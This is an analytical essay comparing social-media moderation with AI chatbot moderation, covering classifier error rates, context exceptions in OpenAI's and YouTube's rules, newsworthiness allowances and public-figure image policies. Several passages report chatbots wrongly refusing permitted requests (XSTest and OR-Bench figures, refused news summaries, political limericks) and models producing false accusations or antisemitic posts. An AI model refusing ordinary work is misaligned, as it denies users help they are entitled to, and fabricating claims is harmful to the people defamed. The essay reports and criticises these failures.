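| TikTok uploads, early 2026 | 370 to 450 million, estimated from the rounded removal rate | Other platforms |
| TikTok video removals, early 2026 | 2 million | Videos that TikTok restricted but did not remove |
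| ChatGPT messages, June 2025 | 2.6 billion | Business and education plans, and other companies' chatbots |
| ChatGPT images, November 2026 | 214 million | Text answers, and other companies' images |

Messages to ChatGPT are not equivalent to posts. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 49% of messages ask for information or advice and 40% ask ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. The second group came to about a billion messages a day in mid-2025. The images ChatGPT generates are easier to compare with uploads, and there are roughly half as many of them as new TikTok videos.

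### Views are a poor guide to harm

A false rumour usually does more damage if ten million people see it than if ten do, so platforms track views. Meta, for instance, estimates what share of views on its services go to content that breaks its rules. Platforms can also use views to decide what reviewers should check, leaving a borderline post alone while few people see it and sending it to a reviewer if it begins to spread.

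Most chatbot answers have one reader, so ranking them by views would give them all the same low priority. Sewell Setzer was the only reader of the chatbot's messages at issue in *Garcia*. Instructions for making a weapon can do enormous harm through a single capable reader. ChatGPT's false accusation against Mark Walters also had one reader, but it caused no actual damages.

A model can also tell thousands of people the same falsehood in slightly different words, and no view counter adds those answers together. Robby Starbuck's figure for how many users received false claims about him came from Google's own chatbot. A platform could check such a figure for a single post against its viewing records, but Google would have to search its logs for every answer that made one of the accusations, assuming it had kept them. A developer therefore needs to estimate how many answers share a fault and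 how much harm each could do to its reader or, through the reader, to others.

Some answers eventually reach a larger audience. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing accounts for 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT. This category includes emails and documents that users may send to other people. The developer usually cannot tell how many people read them.

### Errors that repeat

Thousands of human moderators may apply the same rulebook, but they make different mistakes. One might take a joke for a threat when a colleague would have understood it, so an author who appeals has a reasonable chance of getting a better decision.

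Suppose each reviewer misjudges a certain kind of post 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, two reviewers will both be wrong about the same post only 0.25% of the time. More generally, if *e* is the error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is:

*e² + ρe(1 − e)*

With a correlation of 0.5, that chance rises to about 2.6%. With a correlation of 1, it is 5%, the same as for one reviewer. A program that checks its own decision in exactly the same way is close to a correlation of 1.

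Human moderators are not fully independent, because they share training and guidance, and everyone on a team with no speakers of a dialect may misread it. Models are not perfectly consistent either. In Dai and colleagues' repeated tests, GPT-4.1 refused one article on abortion only some of the time but refused another every time, so asking again would not have helped with the second.

Platforms have this problem too, since software now makes most of TikTok's removals, so the contrast is between moderation by people and moderation by software. Developers face a further difficulty because many operators build products on the same model, and a mistaken refusal in one app can recur in hundreds of others.

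Repetition has some advantages. Two people who send the same request are more likely to receive the same treatment. A consistent error is also easier to find by testing, and the developer may be able to correct it everywhere at once.

### Correcting one item or the whole model

A platform can remove one post without changing any others. Removing a single answer is less useful to a model's developer, because the user has already read it and the model may never produce exactly the same text again. The developer instead changes the model or its instructions, which can alter every later answer on the subject and sometimes answers on other subjects.

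Each day, a model might receive a billion requests and give dangerous advice about medicine doses in 1,000 conversations. If retraining stops this but also makes the model refuse one in every 10,000 acceptable requests it used to answer, it prevents 1,000 dangerous answers a day and causes about 100,000 new refusals. The change may still be right, since a wrong dose can kill someone, but some of the people refused will be nurses and carers who needed the answer.

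Developers can reduce this damage by testing a changed model on a large set of ordinary requests before release. They can also reverse a bad change, as xAI did after Grok's "MechaHitler" posts. Platforms sometimes make equally broad changes when they rewrite a rule or retrain a classifier, but they can still correct a single item.

### A billion requests a day

A hypothetical example shows how volume affects a classifier's errors. Suppose a chatbot receives one billion requests a day, and one in 1,000 breaks the rules (a base rate of 0.1%). A classifier catches 95% of the violations but also wrongly flags one in 200 acceptable requests (a false positive rate of 0.5%).

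Suppose one million of a billion requests break the rules, and a classifier catches 950,000 of them. It also flags 4,995,000 of the 999 million acceptable requests. Only about 16% of its 5,945,000 flags are correct, because acceptable requests outnumber violations by 999 to one, and even a 0.5% error rate on them produces more false flags than there are violations.

If *b* is the base rate, *t* the share of violations that the classifier catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

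*bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)*

The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common violations are. If only one request in 10,000 broke the rules, fewer than 2% of the flags would be correct. On a platform where 0.5% of posts broke the rules, roughly the share that TikTok removes, about 49% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

A developer can try to reduce the false positive rate or add a second check that examines only flagged requests. The table assumes that the second check confirms 95% of the real violations it receives and wrongly confirms some of the first check's false flags, 10% in the third row and 0.5% in the last.

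| Arrangement | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 950,000 | 50,000 | 4,995,000 | 16% |
| One check with a false positive rate of 0.05% | 950,000 | 50,000 | 499,500 | 66% |
| Second check with errors similar to the first | 902,500 | 97,500 | 499,500 | 64% |
| Second check with independent errors | 902,500 | 97,500 | 24,975 | 97% |

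The second row is optimistic because the simplest way to reduce false positives is to raise the score required for a flag, which usually lets more violations through. The last row is also optimistic because the two classifiers' errors are unlikely to be independent. Requests that the first classifier wrongly flags often contain words that will lead another classifier to flag them too. If the second check made all the same decisions as the first, the share of correct flags would remain at 16%.

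A second check is still a good use of computing power because it examines only about 0.6% of the requests, so the developer can use a slower, more careful model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* works in a similar way. At a billion requests a day, its refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500,000 refusals. Many would probably be mistakes, because serious attempts to get help with weapons are much rarer than the violations in this example.

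People could not review every flag from the first check, even for a chatbot with less than half of ChatGPT's 2025 traffic. At five minutes per flag, enough to read a conversation and compare it with the rules, the reviews would require almost 62,000 people working eight hours a day without a break. At one minute per flag, they would still require about 12,400.

Large platforms have hired thousands of moderators, so cost is not the only obstacle to human review. A platform can leave a flagged post online while someone reviews it, but a chatbot user expects an answer within seconds. Reviewers would also read about five million acceptable private requests every day. Chatterji and colleagues avoided that intrusion in their research by using software to classify messages from about 1.1 million conversations, so nobody on the team read them. Human reviewers can be more useful if they examine samples,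 the most serious cases and accounts with repeated flags.

The harm from a false flag depends on what happens next. If the flag only triggers another check, the user may not notice. Losing an answer is worse, and having an account suspended is worse still. ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week in July 2025. If false flags were random, a user who sent that many acceptable messages would have a 12% chance of receiving at least one flag each week. In practice, someone who asks for recipes may never receive one, while a security tester may receive several a day. Automatic bans after a fixed number of flags would therefore disproportionately affect people whose work involves sensitive subjects.

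### Machine-made music on Deezer

Machine-made content can also burden a platform even when no item breaks a content rule. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all its new music (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). If each track lasted three minutes, playing one day's arrivals would take more than six months.

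Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, and it excludes manipulated streams from royalty payments. It labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. In October it promised to add a setting before the end of 2026 that lets users remove these tracks from search results.

Deezer's policy probably helps keep the share of streams low, since listeners are less likely to find music that the service never recommends. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that more than 53,000 people joined Deezer in October 2026, and nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. One track is a low threshold, but the figure suggests that the music reaches more people than its share of streams implies. In the survey itself, of 9,000 people in eight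 countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had no such tracks.

Wendel concludes that people upload these tracks mainly to commit fraud, but the 85% fraud figure is a share of streams, not of tracks or uploaders. A few fraudsters could generate most of the fake streams while thousands of hobbyists upload songs that hardly anyone plays.

### When quantity justifies a rule

Platforms have good reason to limit the quantity of uploads when they compete for something limited, such as storage, reviewers' time or places in search results. Someone who uploads 5,000 tracks a day can make other musicians harder to find even if every track is lawful. A limit on uploads per account addresses this directly and doesn't require an AI detector, because it applies however the person made the music. However, people can evade it by opening more accounts, and a record company adding its old catalogue would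 need an exemption.

Labels need a justification other than volume, because listeners have the same interest in knowing what they are hearing whether ten AI tracks arrive or 90,000. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people failed a blind test that asked them to tell two AI songs from a human one, so a label gives most listeners information they could not get by ear. In the 2026 survey, 80% wanted labels. Deezer commissioned the research and sells its detection technology, so it stands to gain from such results.

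High volume makes labels more reliable. If half of all new tracks were AI-generated, a detector with the imaginary chatbot classifier's error rates would be right about 99.5% of the time when it applied a label. But if 90,000 human-made tracks arrived on the same day, it would also mislabel about 450 of them. Under Deezer's policy, the musicians who made those tracks would also lose recommendations.

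Quantity is a weaker justification for excluding all fully AI-generated music from recommendations. A streaming service already has to choose what to recommend, and it can demote unpopular tracks or accounts with fake streams without checking how anyone made the music, whereas a blanket exclusion treats honest hobbyists like fraudsters. Wendel reports that only 41% of streaming users would filter this music out, while 61% would try it at least once out of curiosity. Even if Deezer argued that its listeners don't want this music, those answers support a setting each listener can choose more than a rule for everyone.

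Deezer has also announced that it will remove tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for several months (Belfiore, *Deezer*, July 2026). PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* gives the period as six months and describes both measures as applying to fully AI-generated music. In October, Wendel still listed removal as a possible future step, so it is unclear how much of the plan Deezer has carried out.

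Fraud is a good reason to delete a track regardless of how many other tracks there are. The rule on unplayed tracks is closer to a pure limit on quantity, but unplayed human recordings take up storage too. The rule is also partly circular, because a track that Deezer refuses to recommend is less likely to get the play that would prevent its deletion.

Private chatbot answers don't compete for an audience, so apart from computing costs, a developer has little reason to restrict them because of their number alone. But a developer can reduce how much material later reaches platforms by limiting how many songs or images an account can generate in a day. Such a limit might have slowed the spread of Grok's sexualized images, but it would not have protected someone whose harasser needed only one image.

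## Exceptions for education, reporting, satire and art

Legitimate content often contains the same words and images as abusive content. A history lesson may quote a racist leaflet, and a surgeon may publish footage of open wounds. Platforms therefore have context exceptions, which permit otherwise banned content because of its purpose or setting. Model developers have written similar exceptions. A platform applies its exceptions to a finished post, but a model has to apply them before the content exists.

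### How YouTube and Meta decide

YouTube's exception covers educational, documentary, scientific and artistic content. If a video breaks YouTube's rules, reviewers consider what context it gives and where. Useful context includes basic facts about the footage, condemnation, an opposing view, satire, or a warning against imitating something dangerous. Surgery footage that explains the operation is more likely to stay online than surgery footage with a title meant to "gross out" viewers.

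When deciding whether a video qualifies for an exception, YouTube considers the title, description, audio and images, but it may disregard comments, tags and the channel's description because viewers don't always see them. For hate speech, violent criminal organizations, suicide and some other subjects, the context must appear in the video or audio itself, since people may watch the video embedded on another site. Some material may get no exception, including bomb-making instructions and unmodified re-uploads of terrorist groups' videos. YouTube expanded its explanation of these exceptions across several policies in December 2025 (Naidu, 2025, *YouTube details out criteria for educational, artistic, and public interest exceptions*).

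Meta relies more on the speaker's intention. Its *Hateful conduct* policy lets users repeat slurs or someone else's hateful speech to condemn it or report on it. They may also use a slur about themselves or in an empowering way. If the intention is unclear in any of these cases, Meta may remove the post. The exception for satire applies only if the post mocks or criticizes the hateful element itself.

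Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy lets users report on, neutrally discuss or condemn terrorist groups and other banned organizations. The Intercept (2023) listed 11 kinds of discussion in which Meta would permit references to such groups, including elections, peace agreements, news reporting and satire.

Both companies expect the person posting to supply the context. A reviewer can look for it in the caption, the surrounding material and sometimes the account's earlier posts. The account's status may matter little. According to YouTube's *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content*, the company enforces its policies consistently regardless of who is speaking, so a news channel would have to explain violent footage just as an unknown uploader would.

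Platforms don't always apply their own exceptions. Meta used to treat calling a member of a banned group "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", as praise in every case. The Oversight Board found that Meta did not apply its exceptions for reporting, condemnation and neutral discussion to the word. Meta acknowledged that it might be removing a significant amount of speech that wasn't praise, particularly by Arabic speakers. It agreed in July 2024 to end the blanket ban.

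In another case, Meta removed a cartoon about the Taliban's oppression of Afghan women, and the Oversight Board described the removal as an error in handling political satire. Meta had once kept its satire exception out of its public rules. It promised to publish the exception only after the Board recommended it, according to Meta's response to a case about the Armenian genocide. Users can hardly supply the right context if they don't know an exception exists.

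### What a model knows about the setting

A model answering a private request has no caption or posting history to examine. It may have the user's stated purpose, the operator's description of the service, the earlier conversation and any text the user has supplied. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer.

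A user's stated purpose is weak evidence because anyone can claim to be a history teacher. Anthropic suggests imagining the same claim coming from 1,000 users. This may help a model estimate how many of them are honest, but it doesn't show whether a particular user is.

An ordinary user has less control over the operator's description. Anthropic's constitution, for example, lets an operator ask Claude to depict violence for fiction writing, though Claude should still watch for signs that the user is a child or that the text would incite violence. Operators can lie too, but they have accounts and businesses to lose. OpenAI gives operators less influence, ranking its rules on extremism, hate, erotica and gore above their instructions.

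The earlier conversation can also make a normally acceptable answer unsuitable. OpenAI gives the example of a user who says they have been considering joining the Islamic State group (ISIS). A factual account of how people become radicalized and travel to conflict zones might suit a student, but OpenAI considers it the wrong answer for this user. It wants the model to explain the group's violence and the legal consequences of joining, and to suggest someone the user could talk to.

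Text the user supplies is firmer evidence because the model can read it. It shows what the user already has, but not why they have it.

### Writing the context into the answer

A moderator can remove, restrict or leave online a video that lacks an explanation but doesn't normally add one, whereas a model can write the explanation in its answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and for an explanation of why it is harmful. The acceptable answer gives a short quotation, identifies it as part of an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s and explains how it dehumanizes people. OpenAI rejects an answer that gives the same quotation and adds only that the slogan was common at the time.

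Judging a model's quotation by whether it comes with a source and criticism, rather than by the model's intentions, is closer to YouTube's approach than to Meta's. Readers can see the source and criticism, but whether a model has intentions is disputed.

The user can still copy the quotation and discard the context around it. People can also trim a video, but cutting text takes only seconds. The context therefore helps the person reading the answer more than anyone who sees the quotation later. It is probably enough to justify repeating an old slogan that is easy to find, but not writing a complete and persuasive pamphlet. OpenAI accordingly forbids its models from writing a new ISIS recruitment pamphlet, even with a disclaimer in front.

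A model can instead supply part of what the user wanted. If a user asks for the ISIS pamphlet, OpenAI's models should offer to explain how such pamphlets use promises of belonging and an "us" against "them" framing, list warning signs of radicalization, and suggest ways to counter the message. That might be all a teacher needs. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added this style of answer, called safe completion, to the Model Spec in September 2025 to replace its earlier refusal style.

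The model can also reply with a question, though this is more useful for finding out what someone needs than for testing whether they are telling the truth. If a museum employee wants text for a display on propaganda, one question could be whether the museum has an original leaflet. If it does, the employee probably needs a translation and a label, not an imitation. But the model can't verify the answer, and a dishonest user may learn from the question what to say next.

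### Rules for sensitive content

OpenAI's Model Spec divides the content it restricts into three groups. The table uses the October 2025 version. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the changes it described in December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concerned teenagers, false premises and how the model describes its own limits, not these exceptions.

| Group | Examples | Exception for purpose or setting | Exception for text the user supplies |
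|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | None, although the model may discuss the subject without graphic detail | None |
| Restricted | Detailed instructions for making weapons, private personal data | None, although general information may be acceptable | Yes, within limits |
| Sensitive | Erotica, extreme gore, extremist propaganda, hateful content | Yes, if the setting and treatment are suitable | Yes, within limits |

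A good reason for requesting restricted content doesn't justify providing the details. A historian and a drug dealer should receive the same general account of methamphetamine, without quantities or temperatures. YouTube takes a similar position on bomb-making instructions, probably because they work equally well with any commentary around them.

The rules for sensitive content are harder to reconcile. OpenAI permits educational and critical uses, but it also says that no "good cause" exception allows a model to supply new disallowed material for research. The two provisions are compatible if the exception for educational and critical uses depends on the form of the answer and not on the user's motive. A researcher may then receive a quotation clearly marked as such, with analysis, but not newly written hateful slogans.

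Other developers leave more to judgment. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow their developers' published rules, contrasts OpenAI's detailed guidelines with Anthropic's training on broader principles and character traits. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should weigh the value of creative work that portrays a crime realistically against the chance that someone could use the information to cause harm. Google, which owns YouTube, uses the platform's wording in its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI and says it may make exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds.

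Filtering the training data can weaken an exception that a developer writes later. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), OpenAI reduced the amount of certain erotic content in GPT-4's training data. A model trained on little material of a certain kind is likely to be worse at producing it, even when the rules allow it.

### One recruitment speech, three requests

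Suppose a violent extremist group publishes a speech urging young men to join it. A journalist wants to show the speech in a YouTube video, another person asks a chatbot to translate it, and a third asks a chatbot to write a new speech in the same style.

The journalist's video breaks YouTube's rules unless an exception applies, so the reviewer looks for context. If the journalist interrupts the speech to identify the speaker, correct false claims and condemn the call to violence, the video has a good chance of qualifying. A critical title above the uncut recording probably would not be enough, because YouTube wants the context for this subject in the video or audio. On Facebook, the journalist would have to make clear that the intention is to report or condemn the speech.

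The person asking for a translation may be the same journalist, a relative of a recruit, a police officer or a member of the group. The model may have only the speech and the word "translate". Under OpenAI's rules, it should normally comply, because models may translate, summarize, classify or correct the grammar of text the user supplies, even if the result would otherwise count as restricted or sensitive. The model must not add new disallowed content, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details. The user must provide the text itself, not just a title or link.

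OpenAI reasons that translating a text adds little risk if the user already has it, particularly when other tools could do the same, and that translation has legitimate uses such as content moderation. This is persuasive when a relative is trying to understand what a teenager has been reading. It is weaker when a recruiter wants a translation for people who can't read the original, because the model's rule is based on what the user already has, while much of the potential harm depends on who reads the translation later.

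If the user says that the translation is for recruiting people, the model should refuse. OpenAI's exception for text supplied by the user does not override its other rules, including its rule against facilitating illicit behaviour. If the user says nothing about the translation's purpose, complying is reasonable, since machine translation is widely available and many people have a good reason to read extremist material. If someone posts the translation, the platform can assess it. On YouTube, a translated speech without commentary would be unlikely to qualify for an exception.

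OpenAI's models should refuse to write the new recruitment speech, although they can explain how such speeches work. The new speech may have the same topic and tone as the translated one, but the usual justification for reporting is missing. Unlike a real speech, an invented one is not evidence of what the group told its followers, and it has no speaker for the journalist to name and criticize.

New propaganda also adds to the supply. A platform could use hash matching to block copies of the original recording, but not a new speech. A recruiter could ask a model for separate versions aimed at students, prisoners or former soldiers. These are good reasons for a stricter rule on creating a text than on quoting one.

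Some requests fall between quoting a speech and writing a new one. A user might supply a recruitment speech and ask the model to shorten it, correct its grammar or make it more rousing. OpenAI's exception mentions summarizing and correcting grammar, but a shorter speech without mistakes may recruit more people. A sensible limit would be to allow only results that are no more useful to a recruiter than the original. That would usually permit a neutral summary in the third person but not a polished version in the speaker's own voice.

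A user might also ask for the speech by name without supplying it. The model would have to reproduce the text from memory or find it online, and OpenAI does not let it retrieve disallowed content from a title. It can still quote briefly in an educational answer. However, models can invent quotations, as ChatGPT invented the accusation against Mark Walters. Journalists are safer supplying the original, because a fabricated quotation would defeat the purpose of the reporting exception and might attribute to someone words they never said.

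### Fiction and jokes

Novelists often need new text, and a convincing novel about a young man drawn into a violent movement may need a persuasive recruiter. YouTube's exception covers artistic work, and the company says that production credits can help by showing that apparent violence is part of a performance. OpenAI's rule on erotica and gore also mentions artistic contexts. Its rule on extremist content mentions news reporting, historical analysis and education, but not art.

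Despite that omission, a model can still help the novelist by writing the scene from the listener's point of view, giving fragments of the speech and showing why they affect him. This may make a better scene than three pages of uninterrupted propaganda. But some serious fiction contains long, persuasive speeches by terrible people, and a writer who wants one will have to write it without the model. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, because anyone can put a request for propaganda inside a story.

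Jokes are often easier to judge because the user may be the target. OpenAI lets a short, balding professor ask for insults about his height and hair, but forbids taunts aimed at a gay child at school. The model can't confirm that the professor is describing himself, but little harm follows if he isn't. His consent overrides OpenAI's default against abuse, but no user can override its rule against demeaning people for characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

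Political satire should often need no exception. A limerick mocking a president usually breaks none of the published rules, yet models in the Oversight Board's 2026 test declined some requests for one. Those refusals are better evidence that the rules were misapplied than that the exceptions are too narrow.

### Mistakes with permitted content

Many of these mistakes happen because software reacts to an alarming word and ignores its context. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in five commercial moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Websites use such services to screen users' posts, and according to the paper, OpenAI's also filters hate speech for ChatGPT. A flaw in one classifier can therefore affect both user posts and model outputs.

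The researchers sent the services more than five million queries drawn from four datasets and found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged reclaimed slurs and material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also wrongly flagged counter-speech, in which someone challenges hatred, although the exceptions for condemnation are supposed to protect it.

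All five services also missed hate speech expressed indirectly, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. For example, a sentence can claim that people's worth depends on the melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a race. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did somewhat better than the others, and the providers may have improved their services since the tests. Making both kinds of error is more worrying than a high rate of one kind, because changing the score required for a flag would reduce one only by increasing the other.

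Training data is one likely cause. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research that found one author had written 70% of the sexist examples and 90% of the racist ones in a widely used collection of hateful tweets. A classifier trained on such data may learn that author's habits instead of how hatred generally differs from criticism.

A platform could instead give a language model its full written policy, including the exceptions. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* warns that the same words can mean different things in different communities, and that human moderators settle hard cases partly by discussing them. The meaning of a reclaimed slur, for example, depends on who is speaking to whom. A chatbot belongs to no group, so it cannot reclaim a slur, but it can help a user edit a poem that does. In that case, the exception for text supplied by the user is a better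 guide than the rule for the model's own language.

Researchers measure chatbots' mistaken refusals with benchmarks of harmless requests that sound dangerous. *XSTest* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 safe requests, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe requests outright with its original system prompt. It refused far fewer without that prompt, so a few cautious instructions had caused many of the errors.

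*OR-Bench* (2024), by Justin Cui and colleagues, is much larger. The researchers used language models to rewrite harmful requests into about 80,000 harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then selected about 1,000 that were especially likely to be refused. They also tested the models on 600 harmful requests. Models that refused more of these generally refused more of the harmless ones too, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings). Safe completion may weaken that link, because it lets a model give a partial answer instead of choosing between helping and refusing.

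Both benchmarks tested models that developers have since replaced, so their figures are a poor guide to how often current chatbots refuse. The benchmarks also consist mostly of short, isolated requests. A model can learn that "kill" is harmless in a question about software and still misjudge the request when a journalist supplies a long speech and asks for a summary.

Developers should test separately for refusals to work on text that users supply. In *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer complained that a model often refused to summarize news articles, most consistently political ones but also some about technology. A reply cautioned against treating the model's stated reasons as accurate error messages. This is one person's experience, but it resembles GPT-4.1's refusals to repeat Wikipedia articles on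 abortion. Developers could easily test for such errors by asking a model to summarize thousands of ordinary news articles, because nearly every refusal would be a mistake.

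## Newsworthiness and public interest

Platforms leave up some posts that break their rules because they judge that the public interest in seeing the posts outweighs the harm. This differs from a context exception, where the post doesn't break the rules. Meta calls the practice a newsworthiness allowance and introduced it in October 2016, after worldwide criticism for removing "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked, burned child running from an attack.

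### How Meta grants an allowance

Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content* describes a procedure that depends on people. Reviewers who see a post that may be newsworthy consider several factors, then send it to Meta's content policy team. Meta considers whether the post reveals an imminent threat to public health or safety, or expresses a view that is part of a current political debate. It also considers whether the country is at war or holding an election, whether the speech concerns politics, and whether the country has a free press.

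Meta weighs a post's news value against the risk of physical, emotional or financial harm, and may remove the post if the risk is too great. If a disturbing post stays up, Meta adds a warning screen and may restrict it to adults.

Anyone's post can qualify for a newsworthiness allowance, and Meta says it doesn't presume that a politician's speech is newsworthy. Even so, politicians received 20 of the 44 allowances it recorded between June 2024 and June 2025, compared with nine of 69 two years earlier. Six of the 44 were "scaled", meaning they could cover, for example, a phrase wherever it appeared.

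One newsworthiness allowance that reached the Oversight Board concerned a video of uniformed men beating and mocking prisoners of war. The caption said the captors were Azerbaijani soldiers, and Meta identifies the prisoners as Armenian. Meta normally removes content that identifies prisoners of war because exposure can endanger them. It found no evidence that anyone was using such videos to mistreat the detainees further, and similar footage was already available. The video could also support campaigns and legal proceedings over serious crimes. Meta left it up behind a warning screen, and the Board upheld that decision.

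### Why a new output rarely qualifies

The case for a newsworthiness allowance is strong when someone has already said or done something, their role makes it matter, and the public would lose a record if the post were removed. The prisoner video meets all three conditions because it apparently shows soldiers holding captives, and a court might one day need the footage.

Suppose a user asks a model for a realistic picture of a senator taking a bribe. The picture would be evidence only of the model's ability to draw it, because the senator has not done what it shows.

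Real misconduct by the senator would be important because the senator holds public office, but the senator had no part in making this picture. The model holds no office, and the user could be anyone. If the user turns out to be a rival candidate who posts the picture, the post is a public act by a public figure, and the platform can consider a newsworthiness allowance for it.

Refusing to generate the picture also doesn't destroy a record, because the picture never existed. The user may lose a good piece of satire, and that loss matters, but the public still knows as much about the senator as before.

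The procedure would also be hard to copy for chatbots. Meta granted about one allowance every eight days, each for material that people could examine, and a chatbot's users can't wait for such a review. A developer could use something like Meta's scaled allowances, but deciding in advance that a whole category of output is acceptable amounts to writing a rule. OpenAI does grant some partners case-by-case exceptions to its usage policies, but it bases them on the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards, not on the news value of a particular output.

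### Facts, quotations and criticism

Users still have an interest in learning about public events, and chatbots now do more to inform them. On the day of the 2024 US election and the day after, ChatGPT gave about two million responses encouraging people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT links to official sources on voting and, after the polls close, gives the Associated Press's live vote counts for the US and Brazil directly.

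In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) found that in June Google's default search still omitted AI answers about elections, although its Gemini chatbot and AI Mode gave them. The omission does little harm in a search engine, because users still see the ordinary results. A chatbot that declines the same question should at least tell the user where to look.

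Requests for accurate quotation are the closest match to Meta's newsworthiness allowance. Meta once allowed news footage of alleged police brutality in Colombia even though a slur was audible in the background. A user might ask a model to transcribe that footage, or to report exactly what a minister said about a minority. The words have already been said, and softening them could make the minister look better than the original statement would. A context exception for news reporting can cover both requests if the quotation is genuine.

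Most written criticism and satire of powerful people, such as political limericks, needs no newsworthiness exception. Images are harder to judge because people can mistake a realistic picture of a politician for evidence.

### OpenAI's rules on public figures

OpenAI at first avoided the difficulty by having its DALL·E image generator refuse requests for images of real people, including election candidates. OpenAI (2024) estimated that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the 2024 election. The company presented the refusals as protection against deepfakes, but the rule blocked both attempted forgeries and caricatures, and the figure doesn't separate them.

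In March 2025 OpenAI ended its blanket block on generating images of adult public figures. *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the change could help with educational, historical, satirical and political speech. The company still tried to block photorealistic images of underage public figures, along with violent, hateful or erotic material that broke its policies. Public figures could opt out of being depicted. OpenAI's Joanne Jang, quoted by BGR, explained that the company did not want to judge who was "important enough".

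Meta makes that kind of judgment when it considers a speaker's role. An opt-out list avoids that judgment but lets powerful people exempt themselves. A president who dislikes being caricatured could join the list, whereas under a newsworthiness test the president's power would be a reason to permit the caricature.

OpenAI was stricter with Sora, the video app it released in September 2025. It tried to block videos of living public figures unless they had consented through a feature of the app. Users could still depict historical figures, and some made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) describes one in which he swears during his "I Have a Dream" speech. OpenAI paused depictions of King in October after his estate complained. It acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but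 said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. According to Fortune (2025), representatives of other figures could make similar requests.

King's family had good reason to object to a realistic video that put obscenities into a speech people still study. But family control generally has little to do with the public interest. A dictator's descendants could use it to block an unflattering but accurate reconstruction of his crimes, and historians would have no say.

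The current rule depends more on whether an image might deceive people. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This wording would prohibit a fake photograph of the senator taking a bribe but not an obvious cartoon of it.

OpenAI had already applied similar reasoning to elections in October. When a user asks for an image that depicts election interference or may discourage voting, ChatGPT now produces a "cartoonified" illustration instead of a photorealistic one. OpenAI aims to keep people from mistaking an imagined scene for a record of real events while leaving room for social commentary. The ban on election interference still applies to cartoons.

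This rule suits a model better than a newsworthiness allowance would. A platform can put a warning on a fake photograph, but a developer can have the model produce a drawing instead, which still looks like a drawing after someone crops and reposts it. Some satire depends on realism, so the rule has a drawback, though a modest one shortly before an election.

The usage policies prohibit "political campaigning", while OpenAI's election statement prohibits only "scaled" campaign messaging and permits some everyday work by campaigns. Bernard noticed the discrepancy in June, and the November policies keep the broader wording. A volunteer who wants a single caricature for a leaflet would struggle to tell whether it is allowed.

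Enforcement is less certain than the wording of the rules suggests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. In the political category, violating images got past the safeguards in 0.35% of tests for one version of the model and 0.71% for the other, compared with 1.06% for the previous model. Those percentages correspond to about one, two and three images out of some 280 prompts, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance.

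Outside tests were less reassuring. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that OpenAI's new image generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of its tests. The figures probably differ so much because OpenAI used an automated grader to count violations of its own policy, while NewsGuard counted images that supported a falsehood. NewsGuard's measure is more relevant to a voter who sees such an image. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated their spring tests of six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company.

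### When an output becomes news

*ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (Pearl, 2026) critiques the new rule and includes a watermarked ChatGPT image of someone destroying ballots. Such an image gives readers useful evidence of what the product will generate, even though the scene is false. Reporters may therefore need to keep an output that its developer has good reason to remove.

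xAI deleted some of Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, and OpenAI agreed to take down existing videos of King, as MPR News (2025) reported. In both cases, the reasons for a newsworthiness allowance applied to the company's conduct. Its system really had produced the material, the company was influential enough for that to matter, and deletion removed part of the record.

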